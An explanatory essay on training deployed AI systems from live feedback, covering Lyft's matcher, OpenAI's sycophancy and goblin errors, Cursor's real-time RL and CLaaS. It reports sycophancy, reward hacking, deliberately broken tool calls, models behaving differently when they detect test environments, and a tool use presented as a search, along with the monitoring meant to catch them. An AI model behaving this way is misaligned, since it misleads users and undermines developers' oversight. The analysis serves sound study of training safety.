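People at Lyft chose the objective, the factors in the value estimate and the filters that limit which drivers the system considers for a request. They also designed the experiments and decided when to release the system. An early version recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some complexities of the marketplace. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers, describes more than a year of revisions. For each revision, a dashboard showed measures in red if they were worse than under the existing system and in green if they were better. The team settled on a version that improved every measure on the dashboard.

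After release, people supervise the system, but each update takes effect without their approval. In effect, Lyft approved a learning rule and its limits instead of a particular set of values. It could not have required statistical evidence for each update, because evaluating a single change took weeks and the values change every few seconds.

Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult for many people", and say this is why such systems are rare in critical operations. Martin adds two practical problems. If the matcher changes while the pricing team is running an experiment, the results are harder to interpret, because everything else should stay constant. Engineers may also find the system harder to improve if they lose track of what it is doing.

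*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning within a deployment from the analysis that people do between deployments. Its main example is HeartSteps, a health programme that sends people walking suggestions by phone. The first version sent suggestions at random so that researchers could measure their effects. They used the results to design an RL algorithm for the second version, which learned when to send suggestions to each person. Between versions, the team has also removed suggestions that did not work, changed the reward and added new sensors. An algorithm that only learns when to send a suggestion cannot make those changes.

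Lyft's system can likewise learn during a deployment that drivers in Miami have become more valuable, but people have to decide whether to change how it offers rides. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines one such change, notifying several drivers about a ride at once. The existing system offers each ride to one driver at a time, and each refusal leaves the rider waiting for another cycle.

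The researchers tested this in a simulation based on 25 minutes of Lyft data from one US metropolitan area. When up to three drivers received each request and the first to accept got the ride, the average time to find a driver fell from about 43 to 39 seconds, and the number and quality of matches rose. The simulation also supports the idea behind the 2021 system. Choosing the best set of notifications in each cycle often gave worse results over time than a slightly less greedy method, because it used up good drivers whom later riders needed.

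These gains depend on drivers accepting rides as often as before. Drivers who accept a ride and then lose it to another driver may become less willing to respond, and a 40% fall in acceptance would cancel most of the benefit. A live experiment would be needed to find out whether acceptance falls.

Lyft's matcher still scores possible pairs every few seconds, using factors such as pickup time, trip length, pay and how busy drivers are. This description doesn't show whether the values introduced in 2021 are still used. Lyft has also announced that it is adopting NVIDIA software, partly to improve matching.

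### Why a language-model agent is harder to automate

Lyft's system learns estimates that are simple enough to inspect. An engineer can look at them on a map and notice that the estimate for a neighbourhood seems wrong, and an error there mostly affects trips that start or end nearby. Nobody can inspect a language model's weight update in this way, and errors in the update can affect unrelated tasks.

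Lyft also gets feedback quickly. It knows the fare and destination when it makes a match, and it handles hundreds of millions of matches a year. Coding agents can come close to this, but the shop's refund agent can't, because the cost of improper refunds may take weeks to appear even though customer ratings arrive quickly.

The matcher's actions are also limited. It can pair a driver with a rider or leave them waiting, and whatever values it learns, it can't assign two riders to one driver. A single bad estimate will usually lose someone a few minutes or a fare. But language-model agents write free text and may use tools whose effects are hard to reverse. Gazi and colleagues note that the chatbots now used as tutors, therapists and health coaches hold open-ended conversations, which require heavy safety guardrails. The shop could have separate software block any refund by its agent that breaks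 business rules, but the agent could still promise a customer money that the shop will never pay.

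## ChatGPT: two training errors that passed human review

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into the same problem as the refund agent, on a much larger scale. It trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Later that year, another reward gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI took months to trace the cause. In both cases, people had tested and approved every version involved.

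### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one candidate model. They first train the candidate to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then train it with RL, using several reward signals to score whether each answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

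Each candidate then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress.
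- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the candidate, and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it.

The April candidate included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

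*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

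### How an added reward can change which answer wins

One user jokingly asked the updated chatbot whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose that during training the model produces two answers to such a question, one frank and one flattering. The total reward is a weighted average of the primary reward and a score based on user ratings, where $w$ is the weight of the ratings:

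$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

With invented scores, the result depends on $w$:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with ratings at 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total with ratings at 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Once the ratings have more than about 43% of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward, so RL makes flattery more likely. This happens even though the primary reward still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin as before.

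Changes that pass their tests separately can also cross this threshold when combined. Suppose engineers are considering a second new signal that scores these answers the same way the ratings do. With either signal alone at 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. With both, they make up 60% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

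### How much users reward flattery

The example assumes that users rate flattery highly, which is only sometimes true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

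The exceptions matter for a company that trains on ratings, because they show that the bias depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on an open website. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Both datasets record votes between answers rather than thumbs ratings, but ChatGPT's ratings also come from people judging replies in their own conversations.

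A modest preference can have a large effect when RL repeatedly reinforces it, as happened when the refund agent learned to promise money. In simulations, models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate susceptible users.

OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory contributed to the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In a related test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

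### Why the update was released, and how the rollback went

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the A/B tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, even if the ratings reward the wrong behaviour. Lyft had better evidence because it also measured outcomes that its reward didn't include.

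Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers despite unfavourable impressions of the model.

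OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI already knew that flattery was a risk. Its Model Spec discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results.

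The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

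OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had returned users to a version with "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Rollback was fast, but its benefit was limited by which versions OpenAI was willing to restore.

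### How a reward for one personality produced goblins

The goblin habit began with a reward signal that OpenAI used to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, and not with user ratings. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, but the reward signal for this style turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. For example, if two answers explained the same software bug, the one that blamed it on a little goblin might score higher.

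OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to check for that too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The overall frequency did not seem alarming, and the habit continued.

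The goblin mentions became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4, released by March 2026. This time staff checked where the word occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. But the other third came from responses without that personality, where no reward for nerdiness applied.

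OpenAI then audited its rewards by having Codex, its coding agent, compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison identifies the reward that was encouraging these words, but it does not isolate their effect on the score, because the outputs that contained them may also have been more playful in other ways.

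To find out why the habit appeared elsewhere, staff tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A reward applied in one context had changed the model's behaviour in others, and OpenAI describes how reused outputs could then reinforce the change:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
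3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Engineers reuse some of those answers as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

Once the word is in the training examples, a model can learn it from them without the original reward. OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This confirms that the habit had entered the data, though OpenAI does not report how much of the later increase came from reusing such examples and how much came directly from the reward.

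### When a habit spreads to other contexts

The goblins prompted a controlled study of the direct effect. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to show a habit under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They used 15 prompts and four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, and trained 120 versions of the models in total.

How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under each training prompt with its activity as its usual assistant, under no special prompt. The more similar the two were before training, the more widely the habit tended to spread afterwards. A model that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so under almost every prompt, but the habit stayed mostly within the training prompt when that prompt was one of some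 more distinctive ones. The correlation between the difference in activity and how well the habit stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

Earlier training also affected how well the habit stayed confined to the training prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured confinement as the rate of goblin mentions under that prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. It was 63.5 percentage points for models trained on goblins only under a special prompt, but 4.8 for models that had previously learned the habit without a system prompt, because they mentioned goblins nearly everywhere. Reusing goblin-filled answers as general training examples could plausibly have a similar effect, although these experiments trained the habit far more directly than OpenAI's reward did.

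To contain such effects, the same study tested a training penalty for moving away from the model's original answers in a reference persona, such as the usual assistant. In an RL experiment where ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42–55% of cases, the penalty reduced it to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and preserved the gains in accuracy. A developer could use the penalty without knowing which unwanted habit a reward might create, but would have to choose which persona to protect. The results come from small models and may not carry over to ChatGPT.

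### Repairing the data as well as the model

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

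Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt against mentioning them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and also covered raccoons, pigeons and other creatures, unless they were unambiguously relevant to the request. The instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

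OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because hundreds of millions of people saw a marked change at the same time and could compare it with the week before. The goblins were harder to notice because they increased from version to version, and a single one could be charming. A rollback would also have been less useful against them, because restoring an old checkpoint does not remove them from the stored answers that will train the next checkpoint.

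The two errors arose in separate releases, both of which staff had tested and approved. They are good evidence that human reviewers can miss a fault their tests do not measure, or notice a sign of it and underestimate it. They provide little evidence about faster automated cycles. With smaller, more frequent updates, staff might have noticed the flattery while it was still mild, or it might have persisted through many versions before anyone read the transcripts. Cursor, which updates its model every few hours, has also had reward errors.

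### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

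When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, and sycophancy fell (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it measured the improvement with the same kind of score that it had rewarded. If it did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. Outside testing offers some support for the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

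OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The goblins, which a test for sycophancy could not have found, appeared in November, six months after OpenAI had promised to take behaviour more seriously.

OpenAI has since developed a check that depends less on guessing what will go wrong, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Software then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct and estimates how common the known kinds will be. OpenAI applied the check retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed "calculator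 hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the calculation as a search.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 substantial changes in the rate of misconduct, while the existing tests correctly predicted 7. The simulation was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming no change, and the model engaged in calculator hacking 21 times as often as predicted.

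The method might have helped with flattery, because it tests candidates on ordinary conversations and does not depend on whether users like the result. But it simulates one answer at a time, so it could miss flattery that builds over a long exchange. The 20 kinds of behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked were all either disallowed content or misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about tools. Goblin metaphors are neither, so someone would still have to decide to track them.

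In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Tests for such behaviour had seldom blocked a release in early 2025, so the decision fits the promised change. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that users love and a few testers find slightly off.

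## Cursor: retraining a coding assistant from live use every few hours

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on user ratings and released a new version every few months. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has used its users' reactions to update its models' weights within hours. It has done this for Tab, which suggests the next change as a programmer types, and for Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a request. Programmers react to both as they work, by keeping or discarding the code, so Cursor gets far more feedback than a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings.

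### Tab and the decision to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor used this traffic to reduce unwanted suggestions, which distract people. A more capable model would only partly help, because the code so far sometimes doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. In those cases, Tab should show nothing.

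GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had handled this with a separate filter that estimated from 11 features whether a suggestion was worth showing, and hid it if the score was below 15%. Cursor trained Tab itself to hold back. In simplified form, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

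$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 when $p$ is 40% and −0.15 when $p$ is 10%. More generally, with a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $c$ for rejection, the threshold is $c/(a+c)$. If Cursor doubled the penalty to 0.5, Tab would learn to show suggestions only when the chance of acceptance was above 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

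The policy gradient needs data from the model being trained (on-policy data), so Cursor released each new checkpoint to users and trained the next one on their reactions. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for Tab to receive about 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations and programmers would again accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing unwanted suggestions, which was the purpose of the reward. But the acceptance rate is nearly the same as the reward, so it has the same weakness as ChatGPT's thumbs ratings in A/B tests. A line that a programmer accepts counts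 as a success even if it contains a mistake.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulation, on coding tasks in software environments that imitate a user's computer. The user is much harder to imitate than the computer, and even the simulated computer is imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently. Training on live use avoids both problems.

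Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the live cycle in March 2026:

1. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current checkpoint. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of interactions.
2. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards. Cursor keeps the formula secret, but Cassano says it looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced.
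3. A training job calculates an update to the weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, which begins to produce data for the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours. Deployment is a small part of it, even though Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte. Each RL step changes relatively little of the model, so Cursor can send its servers a compressed file of the differences. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplies this technology, told Sequoia Capital that the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

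Cursor can retrain its model every few hours because it controls the weights. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use closed models, so they could not retrain this way.

The tests in step 4 measure how well Composer works as a programming assistant. According to the Cursor research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench consists of tasks from coding sessions by the company's own engineers, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines of code. Cursor also has smaller tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asks a question.

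### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report that live training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

The post omits the sample sizes, the margins of error, the length of the test and the number of updates between the two versions. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they have the same weakness as Tab's acceptance rate. The post describes no safety tests, such as checking whether a new checkpoint writes more insecure code or runs more destructive commands. It also doesn't specify who approves a release, if anyone does. Staff monitor the system and change the reward, so people are at least on the loop, but a program may make the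 decision in step 5.

A rough calculation shows that a five-hour cycle can establish little about a single update. If 80% of edits persisted before live training, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 81.8%. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of $\delta$ from a baseline rate $p$ takes about $16p(1-p)/\delta^2$ observations of each version, or about 7,700 edits here. Cursor could collect those quickly. But if the gain came from 50 equal updates, each added less than 0.04 percentage points, and detecting one of them would take about 19 million edits per version. The tests can stop a checkpoint that is clearly worse, but they can't confirm that each checkpoint is better, so small losses could accumulate over many releases.

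### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Live training also rewarded Composer for behaviour that Cursor did not want. The first case involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads files or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. To see why this mattered, suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a difficult request:

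1. A genuine attempt earns $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$ on average, so training makes such attempts less likely.
2. An attempt with a broken tool call drops out of the data, so training never makes it less likely.
3. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. As genuine attempts at difficult requests become less likely, broken calls become more likely.
4. The average recorded reward rises, because many failures are no longer in the data.

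Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but the mechanism doesn't require intent. They fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt at −0.6 is again the better choice.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Under Tab's simplified reward, used here as an example because Composer's is secret, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance would earn −0.15 on average, while a question would earn 0. Zero is the correct reward when Tab does nothing, because nobody asked it for a suggestion, but Composer's users have asked for work.

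Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too often. Asking may have increased later reward even when the request was clear, because the user's answer makes the next edit more likely to succeed. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward, which stabilized the share. They say it would otherwise have fallen sharply.

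### When a reward hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulation simply gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating. They write that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

This depends on users noticing the harm and disliking it, their reaction reaching the data, and someone at Cursor looking at it. Cursor's own cases show that the later steps can fail. A programmer whose request ended in a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but the pipeline threw those examples away. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring of the system with revealing the problem with clarifying questions, and they mention no complaints from users.

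The argument fails when users like the result, as many liked ChatGPT's flattery. A coding agent could similarly reduce dissatisfied follow-up messages by sounding confident that it has finished, at least until the user discovers that it hasn't.

It also fails when users can't see the harm. Suppose Composer makes an error message disappear without fixing the error, or adds a login page with a security flaw. The programmer sees working software, keeps the edit and sends no dissatisfied message, so both measures in the A/B test improve. If someone discovers the flaw six months later, Cursor could have released about 870 more checkpoints in the meantime, and a rollback would not repair the code that users have already kept.

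Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is true, but in a reward hack, the reward has failed to capture what they want.

Simulation also gives developers more chance to catch cheating than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside software library. Cursor found both without user complaints, using monitoring tools that use AI agents. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, staff noticed during that model's simulated training that it had begun to leave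 long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes to use only the terminal. They added rewards to correct such habits.

In both kinds of training, Cursor relied on examining what the model did. Live users provide additional evidence about faults they can see, but only after experiencing them. Dzhulgakov says that training on live use therefore requires a much higher minimum standard, since a failed simulated attempt wastes only some computing time.

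### One attempt at each request

Another disadvantage of live data is that it is hard to use with training methods such as GRPO, which score each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. Composer can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times, but a real programmer makes a request once and sees one result. By the time anyone could repeat the request, the code has changed, and nobody knows how the programmer would have reacted to a different answer.

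The baseline therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the average reward across all requests. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Composer succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average reward is 0.575.

| Result | Score against attempts at the same request | Score against the average of all requests |
|---|---|---|
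| Success, easy request | +0.05 | +0.425 |
| Failure, easy request | −0.95 | −0.575 |
| Success, hard request | +0.80 | +0.425 |
| Failure, hard request | −0.20 | −0.575 |

If the baseline is the overall average, a rare success on a hard request gets no more credit than a routine success on an easy one. These errors cancel out across enough requests, but they make each update noisier. This is one reason a live cycle needs so much data, and it fits Jackson and colleagues' remark that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches. Cursor has not published which baseline it uses.

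Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training is also inefficient. Each update has to be large, and because Cursor trains only on data from the current version, its processors sit idle for long periods while it waits for that data. A company can't build a model this way from the start either, because users would abandon a bad model and stop providing feedback. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, then refines it with live use.

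### CLaaS: reusing each attempt

A smaller company can't collect billions of tokens in a few hours. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), proposes learning more from each attempt by training on it several times. The system stores attempts and their rewards in a replay buffer. Once the buffer holds enough examples, a training process repeatedly draws random batches from it while the agent continues to handle requests. Training changes only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), which the system loads into the running model. The system deletes attempts once they are more than a set number of updates old.

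The CLaaS experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to obey several rules in its system prompt, such as keeping a codeword secret, while a second model tried up to three times to make it break a rule. The second model learned from its earlier attempts, so the first could not rely on fixed answers. A program checked whether the rules had been followed and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Qwen3-8B worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and was tested on all five groups after finishing each group.

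They compared PPO with two other training methods that can learn from single attempts. REINFORCE++ compares rewards across a batch, and SDPO uses written feedback. In SDPO, a slowly changing copy of the model is given an explanation of what went right or wrong, and training moves the model's word-by-word probabilities towards those of the copy. A single failure can then guide changes to every part of the answer.

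| Method | Success on groups not yet used in training | Final success on all groups | Loss on earlier groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| Past feedback placed in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

All three training methods beat the prompt-based approach, which finished slightly below the unadapted model. The first column better indicates how the agent would handle new requests, because the final scores include scenarios the model trained on.

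Reusing old attempts helped up to a point. With REINFORCE++, final success was 31.2% when attempts expired after one update and 43.9% when they expired after 25. At 50, REINFORCE++ training collapsed because the old attempts no longer resembled what the current model would do, though SDPO still improved. The collapse supports Jackson and colleagues' reason for staying on-policy, which is that older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor has enough traffic to discard old data, but a company with a few hundred conversations a day has to find out how long it can safely keep its data.

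These results come from one task, where a program checks every rule as soon as the model answers. Real users don't give such complete feedback. The online shop could write a similar program for its refund rules, which would be a better reward than customers' thumbs-up ratings but would not cover everything the agent says to customers. Fallah and colleagues also don't describe a release gate. Each update goes directly into the model that handles the next request, so a company that used CLaaS with customers would need to add its own tests.

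### Feedback on long tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle, most of Composer's interactions were short, and users responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson's team expected agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished piece of work.

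A fixed five-hour cycle works poorly for such tasks. If a task takes eight hours, Cursor will have released another checkpoint before the user sees the result, so the feedback will concern an older version. If Cursor trained only on tasks that finished in time, the data would favour short tasks and the model would learn little about long ones. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the interval between updates at the time to make training more stable, but he expects the company will later have to lengthen it again to accommodate long tasks.

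Long tasks also make it harder to tell which actions led to success or failure. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and one mistake among them barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method similar to SDPO. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. The training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that step only, to match the changed probabilities without the hint. The model is still trained on the reward for the whole task as well. This method helps with mistakes that developers can identify and describe, but they still have to wait just as long for a user's verdict on the finished work.

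### Cursor since the summer of 2026

Cursor's announcements since then have described named releases, not continuous updates. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, which was acquiring Cursor. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how programmers work with agents. The model was then trained with RL in purpose-built environments. This is offline retraining on data from live use. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (August 2026) also describes RL on prepared tasks, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026) describes a longer RL run weighted towards problems that take many hours.

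Neither these announcements nor the one for Composer 2.5 mentions real-time RL, but Cursor may still be using it. In July the company said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, and it could keep updating those models from live use without announcing it. A five-hour cycle is less suitable for the newer models, however, because Cursor emphasizes their use on tasks that take many hours.

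Cursor also found that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's main test. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of its comparison and removed the data for future models. In an automated cycle, such a leak could let a worse checkpoint through by raising its test score.

The slower releases have come with more safety testing than the March post described. Cursor says it ran its widest set of pre-deployment tests on Grok 4.6, with outside testing after release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to a model card that documents evaluations of the safeguards. Testing on this scale is easier to fit between releases a month or more apart than into a five-hour cycle.

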